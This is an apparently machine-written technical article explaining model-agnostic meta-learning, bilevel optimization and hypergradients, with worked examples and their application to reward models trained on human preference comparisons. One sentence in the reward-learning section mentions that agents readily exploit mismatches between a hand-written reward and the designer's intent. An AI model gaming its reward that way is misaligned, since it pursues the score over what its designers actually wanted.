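# Model-agnostic meta-learning, bilevel programming and hypergradients in reward learning

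## Tasks, nested training loops and reward models

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) trains a machine-learning model to learn a new task from a few examples. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on image classification, curve fitting and reinforcement learning. MAML looks for starting parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) from which a few more training steps will give good performance on any task in a given family, whereas ordinary training looks for parameters that do one task well. This makes MAML a bilevel program, an optimization problem that contains another. Solving a bilevel program by gradient methods requires the hypergradient, the derivative of the outer objective with respect to the outer variable, including that variable's effect through the inner problem's solution.

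Researchers developed these tools largely for few-shot image classification and for tuning training settings. They have also used the tools in reward learning, where the goal of an agent or chatbot is set by a learned score, usually based on human judgements. The same algebra applies, with the complication that the reward can appear in either of the two nested problems.

### Gradient descent and few-shot tasks

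A model with parameters $w$ has a loss $L(w)$, a number that measures how badly it does on some data. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ lists the slope of the loss in each parameter, and gradient descent repeats the step

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \nabla L(w),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data, which makes each step cheap and somewhat noisy. Second derivatives, collected in a matrix called the Hessian, describe how the gradient itself changes as $w$ moves. For a model with a million parameters that matrix has a trillion entries, so nobody wants to write it down.

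In supervised learning, a task is a source of examples together with a loss. Meta-learning uses whole tasks as training examples. Many tasks are drawn from a distribution, and the goal is to perform well on new ones. In few-shot learning, each new task comes with very little data. Finn and colleagues give the example of recognizing a Segway after one or a few pictures, with a model that has already seen many other kinds of object. An $N$-way, $K$-shot classification task has $N$ classes and $K$ labelled examples of each, for a total of $NK$, so a 5-way, 1-shot task has five labelled images.

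Each training task needs two separate sets of data. The model adapts on the support set and is then tested on the query set, which contains examples it did not adapt to. Without the split, a starting point that only made it easy to memorize a support set of five images would look excellent. The query error is a test error for the individual task, but the outer training procedure uses it as its training error. A fair final evaluation therefore needs new tasks as well as new examples.

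### Choosing a regularization strength

The everyday version of a nested loop is older than meta-learning. Suppose a statistician fits a linear model and adds a penalty on large coefficients, so that the model does not chase noise (ridge regression). For a penalty strength $\lambda$, the fitted coefficients $w_\lambda$ minimize

$$L_\lambda(w) = \sum_{\text{training data}} (\langle w, x\rangle - y)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2 .$$

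The statistician cannot choose $\lambda$ by minimizing training error, because that error is always lowest with no penalty. So the statistician sets some data aside for validation, fits the model at several values of $\lambda$, and keeps the value with the lowest validation error $E(w_\lambda)$. Fitting $w$ is the inner loop, and searching over $\lambda$ is the outer loop. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, use this example and point out that $\lambda$ does not appear in the formula for the validation error, so it affects that error only by changing the fitted $w$.

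With one coefficient the arithmetic is short. Take training data with $\sum x^2 = 4$ and $\sum xy = 8$, which give $w_\lambda = 8/(4+\lambda)$, and one validation point at $x=1$, $y=1.5$, which gives $E = (w-1.5)^2$. At $\lambda = 1$ the fitted coefficient is 1.6, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dE}{d\lambda} = \frac{dE}{dw}\cdot\frac{dw_\lambda}{d\lambda} = 0.2 \times (-0.32) = -0.064 .$$

This is the hypergradient. It is negative, so a slightly stronger penalty would lower the validation error (the best value is $\lambda = 4/3$).

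Tuning one number doesn't require a hypergradient, since trying ten values works fine. Franceschi and colleagues say random search can handle up to a few dozen such settings and model-based search up to a few hundred. With hypergradients, the outer variable can be an entire layer of a neural network or, as in MAML, all of a network's starting parameters. But there is no formula like $8/(4+\lambda)$ for a neural network, so the derivative of $w$ with respect to $\lambda$ has to come from the training run or from a condition that holds at its end.

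### Why people compare behaviour instead of scoring it

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards discounted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat, where the state is the room temperature, the action is heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. For the thermostat, $Q(65°\text{F}, \text{on})$ includes the expected rewards from later steps when the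 room is comfortable, even if it is still cold at the next step. Policy-gradient methods train the policy directly, by making each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it.

The thermostat's reward takes one line to write, but most goals are harder to express as a reward. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) considers a robot that should open a door. A reward given only when the door is open provides almost no guidance while the robot is still moving haphazardly. A richer reward, such as one based on the door's angle and the robot's closeness to the handle, gives guidance at every step but may not match what the designer wanted, and agents are good at finding the mismatch.

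Demonstrations are an alternative when people can give them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses behaviour that a person can recognize but not necessarily perform, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, called a tie, or said they could not compare them. They took three to five seconds to answer on average. In some domains, people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores. A neural network learned a reward function from the answers while the agent trained on that function's current estimate. Most of the benchmark tasks, which used Atari games and simulated robots, needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a backflip, which had no obvious reward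 formula.

This is preference-based reinforcement learning, and the learned function is the reward model. Language-model developers use the same scheme with a simpler environment. In Lambert's description, the prompt serves as the state and the whole response is a single action, with one reward at the end and no discounting.

A single comparison takes little effort, but according to Hejna and Sadigh, deep-learning methods of their day still needed thousands to tens of thousands of them for a single robot task. Data is even scarcer when the goal is to fit one person's preferences. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that an individual user will answer only a few questions, while pooling everyone's answers mixes conflicting preferences. This is a few-shot problem, which is one reason MAML looked attractive for reward learning.

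### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A comparison says which of two things is better and not by how much, so fitting a reward to comparisons takes an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. Nearly all the work in this area uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $\psi$ for the parameters of the reward model and $R_\psi(\tau) = \sum_t r_\psi(s_t, a_t)$ for its total over a trajectory segment $\tau$. The probability that a person prefers segment $\tau^1$ to segment $\tau^2$ is then

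$$P_\psi(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{e^{R_\psi(\tau^1)}}{e^{R_\psi(\tau^1)} + e^{R_\psi(\tau^2)}} = \sigma\big(R_\psi(\tau^1) - R_\psi(\tau^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

When two segments differ by 1 in total reward, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being preferred. A difference of 2 raises that chance to 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win.

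Training minimizes the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the recorded answers:

$$L_{\text{pref}}(\psi) = -\sum \Big[\mu_1 \log P_\psi(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) + \mu_2 \log P_\psi(\tau^2 \succ \tau^1)\Big],$$

where $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is $(1,0)$ if the person chose the first segment, $(0,1)$ for the second and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for a tie. If the model puts the chosen segment ahead by 1, that comparison costs 0.31. If it has the order backwards by the same margin, the cost is 1.31. For text, with a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the same loss becomes

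$$L_{\text{pref}}(\psi) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y^+) - r_\psi(x,y^-)\big).$$

These formulas use only differences, so adding a constant to every response's score changes nothing, and neither does adding one to every step's reward when the segments are equally long. Because the data therefore don't determine the reward's zero point, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a fixed mean and spread before the agent used them. Plain Bradley–Terry also treats a mistake as almost impossible once the gap is large, but real people press the wrong button at a fairly steady rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which limits any predicted probability to 95%. Training this early reward model also involved a simple outer loop, in which they tuned a regularization strength on held-out comparisons, much as the statistician does. They adjusted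 it so that the loss on those comparisons stayed 10% to 50% above the loss on the training data.

### Two roles for the reward parameters

Papers on nested training for reward models use the terms "inner loop", "outer loop" and "meta-learning" for two different constructions.

In role A, the reward parameters are the inner variable. Each task has its own preferences, and the inner loop uses a few comparisons to adapt the reward model to that task from a learned starting point. For Hejna and Sadigh, a task is a robot chore. For Cai and colleagues, it is a person whose reward is a weighted sum of shared scoring functions, and the inner loop adjusts only the weights. The outer loop improves the starting point by reducing the preference loss measured after adaptation. Both loops use supervised learning, and neither requires training an agent on the reward.

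In role B, the reward parameters are the outer variable. The inner loop trains an agent on the current reward, and the outer loop changes the reward based on an evaluation of the trained agent. The simplest version is in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018). A game-playing policy takes one gradient step on the game score plus a learned bonus, and the updated policy's score then determines how the bonus changes. *Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues) updates a Q-function on the learned reward and tests whether the Q-values agree with human comparisons. In *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024), the inner loop fine-tunes a language model, and the outer loss is low when the fine-tuned model gives preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones.

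The papers use conflicting notation. In much of the reinforcement-learning work, $\theta$ denotes the policy, and the reward parameters are written as $\psi$, $\eta$, $\phi$, $\nu$ or $x$. Here $\lambda$ always denotes the outer variable, $w$ the inner variable, $\theta$ MAML's initialization, and $\psi$ the reward parameters.

| | Role A | Role B |
|---|---|---|
| Outer variable $\lambda$ | $\theta$, the starting point for the reward parameters | $\psi$, the reward parameters |
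| Inner variable $w$ | $\psi$, adapted to one task or user | the agent's policy or Q-function |
| Outer loss | preference loss of the adapted reward model on the query set | how the trained agent does, by human comparisons or a trusted score |

The difference has a sharp consequence for a popular shortcut. Because second derivatives are costly, many users of MAML leave them out, which gives a first-order approximation of the hypergradient. Take one inner step in role A, on a support-set loss $L_S$, and judge the result by a query-set loss $L_Q$:

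$$\psi' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_S(\theta), \qquad \nabla_\theta L_Q(\psi') = \nabla L_Q(\psi') - \alpha \nabla^2 L_S(\theta)\, \nabla L_Q(\psi') .$$

Dropping the second derivative leaves $\nabla L_Q(\psi')$, an ordinary gradient at the adapted parameters, which may be a good or a poor guide for the outer update. This term remains because the outer variable is the inner loop's starting point, so shifting it shifts the adapted parameters by roughly the same amount.

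Now take one inner step in role B. The agent's parameters $w$ move according to an inner loss that contains the reward, and an outer loss judges the new agent:

$$w' = w - \alpha \nabla_w L_{\text{in}}(w, \psi), \qquad \nabla_\psi L_{\text{out}}(w') = -\alpha\, \nabla^2_{\psi w} L_{\text{in}}(w,\psi)\, \nabla L_{\text{out}}(w') .$$

The agent's starting point $w$ does not depend on the current $\psi$, so the reward affects $w'$ only through the inner gradient. The hypergradient is therefore a multiple of the mixed second derivative, taken once in $\psi$ and once in $w$. Without that derivative, the hypergradient is exactly zero and the reward never changes. The same is true of the penalty strength in ridge regression, which affects the outer loss only through the fit.

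Additional inner steps do not change this. Jia derives the gradient for any number of steps as a sum with one term per step, and every term contains a mixed derivative. The formula also contains products of ordinary Hessians, which are second derivatives in $w$ alone, and one could drop those and still have a usable estimate. The mixed derivative does not always require much computation. Zheng and colleagues show that with policy gradients it is a product of two first derivatives, the gradient of the reward in its own parameters and the gradient of the policy's log-probability. So the term that role B needs may take little computation to keep, and the main danger is copying MAML's shortcut without checking what it removes.

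The first-order gradient is zero only if the reward affects the outer loss solely through the agent's update, which is not the case for some methods in role B. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy fully on the current reward, collects human comparisons of that policy's trajectories, and scores those comparisons with the same reward model. So $\psi$ enters the outer objective both directly, in the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and through the policy that produced the trajectories. Cutting the path through the policy leaves the direct part, which is ordinary reward fitting on the trajectories already collected. Chakraborty and colleagues regard this omission as a flaw in standard practice, because a different reward would have led to different trajectories to compare. The complete method of Liu and colleagues adds the ordinary preference loss on $\psi$ to the outer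 loss, so a first-order version would also keep training $\psi$, but it would lose the bilevel part without raising an error.

The label "Hessian-free" can mislead, because a method with that label may still account for the reward's effect on the policy. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) applies the label to one such method, which is of the same type as *PARL*. The agent earns extra reward for keeping its actions varied, so the best policy has a known formula in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's Q-value and τ is a temperature. The method differentiates this formula instead of inverting a Hessian.

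## How MAML learns a starting point

MAML uses gradient descent in both of its loops. The inner loop adapts the model to each task, and the outer loop improves the shared starting parameters $\theta$.

### The algorithm

Finn and colleagues start from random parameters $\theta$ and choose two step sizes, $\alpha$ for the inner loop and $\beta$ for the outer loop. Training then repeats four operations:

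1. Draw a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
2. For each task $i$, compute the gradient of the support-set loss at $\theta$ and take one step, $w_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{S_i}(\theta)$.
3. Evaluate each adapted model on its own task's query set, which gives the loss $L_{Q_i}(w_i')$.
4. Add up the query losses and move the shared starting point to reduce the total, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_{Q_i}(w_i')$.

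All the tasks start from the same $\theta$. Each round discards the adapted parameters $w_i'$ and keeps only $\theta$. Step 4 is unusual because it differentiates the losses at $w_i'$ with respect to $\theta$. After training, adapting to a new task requires only step 2. The inner loop can take several gradient steps, and the number can differ between training and use. For example, the models for MiniImagenet, an image benchmark, took five gradient steps per task in training and ten at test time.

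### The one-step hypergradient

For a single task the outer loss is $F(\theta) = L_Q(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_S(\theta))$. Suppose $\theta$ shifts by a small vector $\delta$. The adapted parameters shift by $\delta$ as well, because the inner step now starts from a different place. But the support gradient also changes, by about $\nabla^2 L_S(\theta)\,\delta$, and this changes the step. Altogether $w'$ shifts by $(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_S(\theta))\,\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the chain rule gives

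$$\nabla F(\theta) = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_S(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L_Q(w') .$$

The query gradient $\nabla L_Q(w')$ measures how the held-out loss changes as the adapted parameters move. The matrix in front converts this into a gradient with respect to the starting point by accounting for the inner step. In a direction where the support loss has curvature $h$, the matrix multiplies the query gradient by $1 - \alpha h$. This factor is 1 when there is no curvature and zero when $h = 1/\alpha$. For a quadratic loss, the inner step at $h = 1/\alpha$ lands on the minimum in that direction from any starting point, so the starting point makes no difference there. Above $h = 2/\alpha$, the factor is below $-1$, and the inner step overshoots so far that it ends up further from the minimum than it began. The first-order approximation replaces the matrix with $I$.

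A short expansion gives another view of what the outer loop rewards. For small $\alpha$,

$$L_Q\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_S(\theta)\big) \approx L_Q(\theta) - \alpha\, \nabla L_Q(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_S(\theta) .$$

The first term is the loss without any adaptation. The second term falls when the support and query gradients point the same way, so a step that helps on the support examples also helps on the held-out ones. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) expand the gradient itself in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* and likewise find that MAML both lowers the average loss and increases the agreement between gradients from different batches of the same task. The approximation holds only while the inner loop makes small changes to the parameters.

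### Two tasks that adapt at different speeds

An example with one parameter and two tasks shows the effect on the starting point. Let each task have the loss $\tfrac12 a(\theta - c)^2$, with $(a, c) = (1, 0)$ for a flat task and $(4, 3)$ for a steep one, and let $\alpha = 0.2$. Each task's support and query losses are the same, so there is no sampling noise.

Joint training minimizes the sum of the two losses with no inner loop. It settles at the average of the two solutions weighted by curvature, $\theta = (1 \cdot 0 + 4 \cdot 3)/5 = 2.4$. For MAML, one inner step multiplies the distance to a task's solution by $1 - \alpha a$, which is 0.8 for the flat task and 0.2 for the steep one. The loss after adaptation is therefore

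$$\tfrac12\, a(1-\alpha a)^2 (\theta - c)^2 ,$$

and the weights change from $a$ to $a(1-\alpha a)^2$, or 0.64 for the flat task and 0.16 for the steep one. MAML settles at $\theta = 0.16 \cdot 3 / 0.8 = 0.6$.

| | Joint training, θ = 2.4 | MAML, θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss before adaptation | 3.60 | 11.70 |
| Flat task after one step | 1.843 | 0.115 |
| Steep task after one step | 0.029 | 0.461 |
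| Total loss after one step | 1.872 | 0.576 |

MAML's starting point is over three times better than the joint one after adaptation, although it is over three times worse beforehand. One adaptation step covers most of the distance to the steep task's solution from almost anywhere, so starting near that solution helps little. On the flat task, one step covers only a fifth of the distance, so a bad start remains mostly uncorrected. The hypergradient at $\theta = 2.4$ shows the same imbalance. The flat task contributes $0.8 \times 1.92 = 1.536$ and the steep task $0.2 \times (-0.48) = -0.096$, so the first outer step moves $\theta$ towards zero.

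In general, joint training picks a point close to the solutions of the likely tasks, while MAML picks one close to the solutions of tasks that are both likely and hard for gradient descent (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2019, *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*). The strength of this effect depends on the step size. In the example, the flat task has the larger weight only for $\alpha$ between 1/7 and 1/3. Below that range the inner step is too short to make much difference, and above it the step overshoots on the steep task, which becomes the one that adapts badly.

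Small support sets can also reverse the lean. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, solve the case of linear regression exactly and find an extra weight on each task from the noise in its inner gradient. With one parameter and $s$ support examples the weight becomes

$$a(1-\alpha a)^2 + \frac{2\alpha^2 a^3}{s} .$$

The noise term grows with the cube of the curvature, so it mostly affects steep tasks. If the two losses above came from such a regression with ten support examples each, MAML would start at about 1.53 instead of 0.6. With one support example each, it would start at 2.64, which is closer to the steep task than the starting point from joint training.

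Collins and colleagues identify when MAML is worth the extra computation, assuming the support sets are large enough to make noise negligible. The tasks must differ in difficulty, and the solutions of the hard tasks must lie close together and far from those of the easy tasks. If $R$ is the distance between the centres of the two groups and $r_H$ is the spread (variance) of the hard solutions, joint training has about $1 + R^2/r_H$ times the excess error of MAML after adaptation. They tested this on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, using five characters from one alphabet for each hard task and five from different alphabets for each easy task. On new hard tasks, MAML scored 81.2% when the tasks came from several alphabets and 95.4% when training and testing each used a single hard alphabet. Joint training scored between 45% and 49%.

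That fits the theory, but the baseline was weak, scoring about 70% even on easy training tasks. Collins and colleagues also cite several papers in which a network trained without an inner loop to distinguish all the training classes learned features about as good as MAML's for few-shot image classification. So the experiment is better evidence for the claim about which tasks benefit from MAML than for MAML's advantage over the best alternative.

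Any shared starting point is a compromise between tasks. At $\theta = 0.6$, the two tasks have hypergradients of 0.384 and −0.384, which are equal in size but opposite in direction. *Learning to Forget for Meta-Learning* (Baik, Hong and Lee, 2019) measured this conflict in image classifiers as the average angle between one task's outer gradient and the sum over the batch. The angle was larger in the deeper layers, which hold more task-specific features. Before adaptation, the paper's method shrinks each layer's starting weights by a factor that a small extra network computes from the new task's gradients.

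### The experiments of 2017

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on regression, image classification and reinforcement learning, always with small networks. The numbers in this part come from the version of MAML that uses full second derivatives.

In the regression problem, each task was a sine wave with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5 and a phase between 0 and π. The model had to predict the whole curve from $K$ points with inputs between −5 and 5. It had two hidden layers of 40 units and was trained with $K = 10$ and one inner step of size 0.01. The main baseline was a network pretrained on all the curves together and then fine-tuned on the new points with a tuned step size. With five points from a new curve, MAML's mean squared error fell from 0.67 after one gradient step to 0.35 after ten, although its training had optimized for one step. The pretrained network's error fell from 2.41 to 2.19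 over the same steps. When all the points came from one half of the input range, MAML could still reconstruct the other half of the curve.

Nichol and colleagues explain why pretraining does so badly here. In their version, the phase covers the full circle, so the curves average to zero everywhere and joint training produces a network that outputs zero. MAML's starting network also outputs roughly zero before it adapts, but its internal features let a few steps turn that flat line into the right sine wave. Many settings of the weights give the same flat line, and joint training doesn't favor the ones that adapt well. Averaging the weights of trained networks didn't work either. Finn and colleagues trained 500 separate networks on 500 curves and fine-tuned from their mean weights, and the best variant still had an error of 2.71 after ten steps.

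The image experiments used a network with four convolutional layers. Omniglot has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people, and 1,200 of the characters were used for training. MiniImagenet, which is much harder, has 100 classes of colour photographs, and 64 of the classes were used for training.

| Task | Best earlier result | MAML |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | 98.4% | 98.7% |
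| Omniglot, 5-way 5-shot | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 95.0% | 95.8% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 1-shot | 43.56% | 48.70% |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 5-shot | 60.60% | 63.11% |

MAML's margins on Omniglot mean little because scores were already near 100% and the earlier papers split the characters differently. Its gains on MiniImagenet were more convincing. There it beat matching networks, which classify by comparing images, and a recurrent network that learns its own update rule. Fine-tuning a pretrained network reached only 28.86% accuracy with one example per class, where guessing gives 20%.

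The way MAML's network used batch normalization helped it in the evaluation. Batch normalization rescales each layer's activations by their mean and spread over the current batch. At test time that batch consisted of query images, so the prediction for one image depended partly on the others. Nichol and colleagues call this transduction and mark both MiniImagenet scores as having used it. A classifier that receives its images one at a time would not have this information.

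The reinforcement-learning tests used a policy network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The support set was a batch of trajectories from the starting policy, and the query set was a new batch from the adapted policy. In the simplest problem, a point had to move to an unknown goal in a square, and the reward was its negative squared distance from the goal. The average return rose from −40.4 before adaptation to −11.7 after one policy-gradient step and −3.3 after two.

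The locomotion problems used a simulated two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", which had to run at a given speed or in a given direction. On the forward-or-backward task, the cheetah's return rose from −50.7 to 293.2 after one gradient step and to 315.7 after three. The same network pretrained on all the tasks adapted much more slowly, and in some cases did worse than a random start. This is plausible when half the tasks reward running forwards and half reward running backwards. However, the goals were simple enough to identify from a few random movements. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, MAML needs more time as tasks become more complex, because complex tasks require better exploration.

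### What "model-agnostic" covers

"Model-agnostic" means that MAML does not prescribe an architecture. Earlier methods often needed a recurrent network, or a network built to compare pairs of images. MAML needs a model with a parameter vector and a loss smooth enough for gradient-based training, and it adds no parameters of its own. The same algorithm could therefore handle sine waves, photographs and robots, and researchers could later apply it to reward models. It has also been used outside machine-learning benchmarks. *Meta-learning for cosmological emulation* (2025) uses MAML to train a fast substitute for a slow calculation about the distortion of galaxy images, then adapts it to new samples of galaxies. The MAML version was more accurate on average than one pretrained on a single sample. But training from scratch for one new sample needed only about 80% as many examples as MAML's pretraining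 and fine-tuning together, so MAML saves data only from the second new sample onward.

MAML still requires all the tasks to fit the same parameter vector, so a network with five outputs cannot take on a 20-way task without changes. It also needs a supply of related training tasks. A less obvious requirement concerns the model's depth. Arnold, Iqbal and Sha (2019) show in *When MAML Can Adapt Fast and How to Assist When It Cannot* that a model can fail to meta-learn even if it can represent every task perfectly.

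Their example is a family of straight lines through the origin, with a random slope $s$ for each task that is as likely to be negative as positive. The shallow model is $\hat y = cx$. By symmetry its best starting point is $c = 0$, and one inner step moves $c$ to $\alpha s$ (with a constant factor absorbed into $\alpha$). Unless $\alpha$ happens to be 1, it misses. Now write the same model with a redundant weight, $\hat y = abx$, and start from $a = 1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ and $b = 0$. This also predicts zero for every input. One step leaves $a$ unchanged, because its gradient contains the factor $b = 0$, and moves $b$ to

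$$b' = 0 - \alpha\, a\,(0 - s) = \sqrt{\alpha}\, s ,$$

so the new slope $ab'$ is exactly $s$. The model solves any task in one step, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The additional weight does not let the model represent any new lines. It gives the outer loop somewhere to store an effective step size, $\alpha a^2$, which the shallow model has no way to change.

Arnold and colleagues found the same pattern in classification. A linear classifier trained with MAML stayed at chance accuracy on tasks it could in principle solve, but adding two or three linear layers brought it close to perfect accuracy. Deep networks already have the freedom that these extra layers provide. The 2026 survey describes a proof that MAML with a sufficiently deep network of a standard type is a universal approximator. With the right starting point, its gradient update can produce practically any mapping from a support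 set and a new input to a prediction. The proof shows that such a starting point exists, but training may not find it.

### Learning the step size as well

If a spare layer helps by storing a step size, one could also learn the step size directly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-SGD*, replace the number $\alpha$ with a vector that has one entry for each parameter of the model, and the outer loop trains it together with $\theta$:

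$$w' = \theta - \alpha \circ \nabla L_S(\theta), \qquad \frac{\partial L_Q(w')}{\partial \alpha_j} = -\big[\nabla L_S(\theta)\big]_j \big[\nabla L_Q(w')\big]_j .$$

Here $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The derivative for $\alpha_j$ needs no second derivatives. The outer loop increases the step size for parameter $j$ when that parameter's support and query gradients agree in sign, and reduces it, below zero if necessary, when they disagree. The adapted model can therefore move in a direction quite different from the plain gradient.

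In the example with two quadratics, a learned step size removes the compromise. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the steep task reaches its solution in one step from any starting point, so $\theta$ can equal the flat task's solution, and the total loss after adaptation falls from 0.576 to zero. Real problems have far more tasks than step sizes, so the gains there are smaller. On 5-way MiniImagenet, Li and colleagues used one inner step and scored 50.47% with one example per class and 64.03% with five, while MAML restricted to one step scored 44.40% and 61.11%. The advantage over MAML's published five-step scores is within the error margins in both settings, and the same holds for returns on point navigation. The main benefit was therefore faster adaptation, but it required learning twice as many parameters.

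Choosing $\alpha$ by hand is unreliable. When Li and colleagues raised MAML's inner step size from 0.01 to 0.1 on sine waves of varying frequency, the five-point error rose from 1.13 to 1.77. On *Meta-Dataset* (2019), a benchmark that combines several image collections, an increase of the same size, to about 0.1, greatly improved first-order MAML. *Meta-learning with negative learning rates* (2021) proves that, for a class of linear regression problems with more parameters than data, the best inner step size during training is negative, although adapting to a new task still requires a positive one.

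### Unstable training and its repairs

MAML can be described in four lines, but it can be hard to train. In *How to train your MAML*, Antoniou, Edwards and Storkey (2018) ran one version with three random seeds, and two of the runs became erratic. They also failed to reproduce the original score of 95.8% on 20-way, 1-shot Omniglot. Their copy scored 91.27%, and another group had already reported difficulty reproducing this result.

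They trace much of the instability to the length of the calculation. With five inner steps, the hypergradient passes through a four-layer network many times, and repeated multiplication by similar factors can make it explode or vanish. The network has no skip connections, the shortcuts between layers that usually limit this problem. The original method uses only the loss after the last step, so the parameters at earlier steps affect the outer loss only through the later steps.

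The theory points to a further difficulty. Gradient descent with a fixed step size is safe when the curvature of the loss has an upper limit. Fallah and colleagues show that MAML's outer loss may have no such limit even if every task's loss does. Their bound on its curvature is

$$4L + 2\rho\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_i \|\nabla L_i(\theta)\| ,$$

where $L$ limits the curvature of each task's loss $L_i$ and $\rho$ limits how fast that curvature changes. The bound grows with the tasks' gradients, so an outer step size that works late in training may be too large at the start. They estimate the gradients from a sample of tasks and shrink $\beta$ when they are large. The inner step size needs care too: *Theoretical Convergence of Multi-Step Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020) guarantees convergence only if $\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to the number of inner steps.

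Antoniou and colleagues made six practical changes to MAML and named the result MAML++. They compute the query loss after every inner step and train on a weighted sum of these losses, gradually shifting the weight towards the last step. They use first-order gradients, which take less compute, for the first 50 of 150 epochs, and saw no exploding or vanishing gradients after that. They also decay the outer step size over training. Two changes concern batch normalization. The original method used one set of learned offsets for all inner steps and kept no running averages, although the activations change with every step. MAML++ keeps separate offsets and running averages for each step. It also learns a step size for each layer at each inner step, which takes far fewer extra parameters than Meta-SGD. The table shows the effect of adding each change alone to plain MAML, except for the two batch-normalization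 changes, which are added together.

| Version | Accuracy, 20-way 1-shot Omniglot |
|---|---|
| MAML, replication | 91.27% |
| Query loss after every step | 91.53% |
| First-order gradients early in training | 92.30% |
| Decaying outer step size | 93.03% |
| Batch normalization per step | 95.35% |
| Learned step size per layer and step | 95.77% |
| All changes (MAML++) | 97.65% |

Learned step sizes and batch normalization account for most of the gain in accuracy. Computing the loss after every inner step adds almost nothing to accuracy, but it is the change that made training stable. On MiniImagenet, MAML++ reached 52.15% with one example per class and 68.32% with five, against 48.25% and 64.39% for the replication of MAML. Antoniou and colleagues took both sets of test scores from an ensemble of each run's three best checkpoints, so the replication is the right comparison. With only one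 inner step, which takes less than a third of the computing time of five, MAML++ still scored 51.05% with one example per class.

MAML's performance remained sensitive to the choice of normalization. *TaskNorm* (2020) compared many kinds of normalization in first-order MAML and found that those that rescale each image separately did much worse than those designed for meta-learning.

MAML's training instability has reappeared with language models. *MAML-en-LLM* (2024), which uses MAML to improve how language models learn from examples in their prompts, reports spiky losses and extreme sensitivity to the learning-rate schedule, and recommends gradient clipping and early stopping. In *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (2025), the smallest model memorized its support examples without improving on the query set, the small and medium models trained smoothly, and the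 largest trained less smoothly and may need stabilizing measures such as adaptive inner step sizes.

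## Meta-learning as a bilevel program

Tuning a penalty strength and training MAML's starting point have the same structure, because both require a finished inner training run to evaluate the outer variable. *A Bridge Between Hyperparameter Optimization and Learning-to-learn* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2017) proposed a common framework for the two. In 2018, Franceschi and colleagues wrote this framework as a bilevel program, proved when a finite training run is a good substitute for the exact inner solution, and built a few-shot learning method on the bilevel program.

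### One program for two fields

The program is

$$\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} f(\lambda), \qquad f(\lambda) = \inf\big\{ E(w, \lambda) : w \in \arg\min_u L_\lambda(u) \big\},$$

where $L_\lambda$ is the inner objective, $E$ is the outer objective and $\Lambda$ is the set of allowed values of $\lambda$. For each $\lambda$, only the minimizers of $L_\lambda$ count. If there are several, $f$ uses the one with the lowest outer loss.

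*Investigating Bi-Level Optimization for Learning and Vision from a Unified Perspective* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) traces bilevel problems to Stackelberg games in economics, in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes its best reply. Checking that a point is locally optimal is NP-hard, even when everything in both levels is linear.

Franceschi and colleagues match the terms of the two fields as follows.

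| Bilevel program | Hyperparameter optimization | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inner variable $w$ | the model's parameters | the parameters of each task's model |
| Outer variable $\lambda$ | hyperparameters | the meta-learner's parameters |
| Inner objective $L_\lambda$ | training error | training errors on the tasks |
| Outer objective $E$ | validation error | meta-training error |

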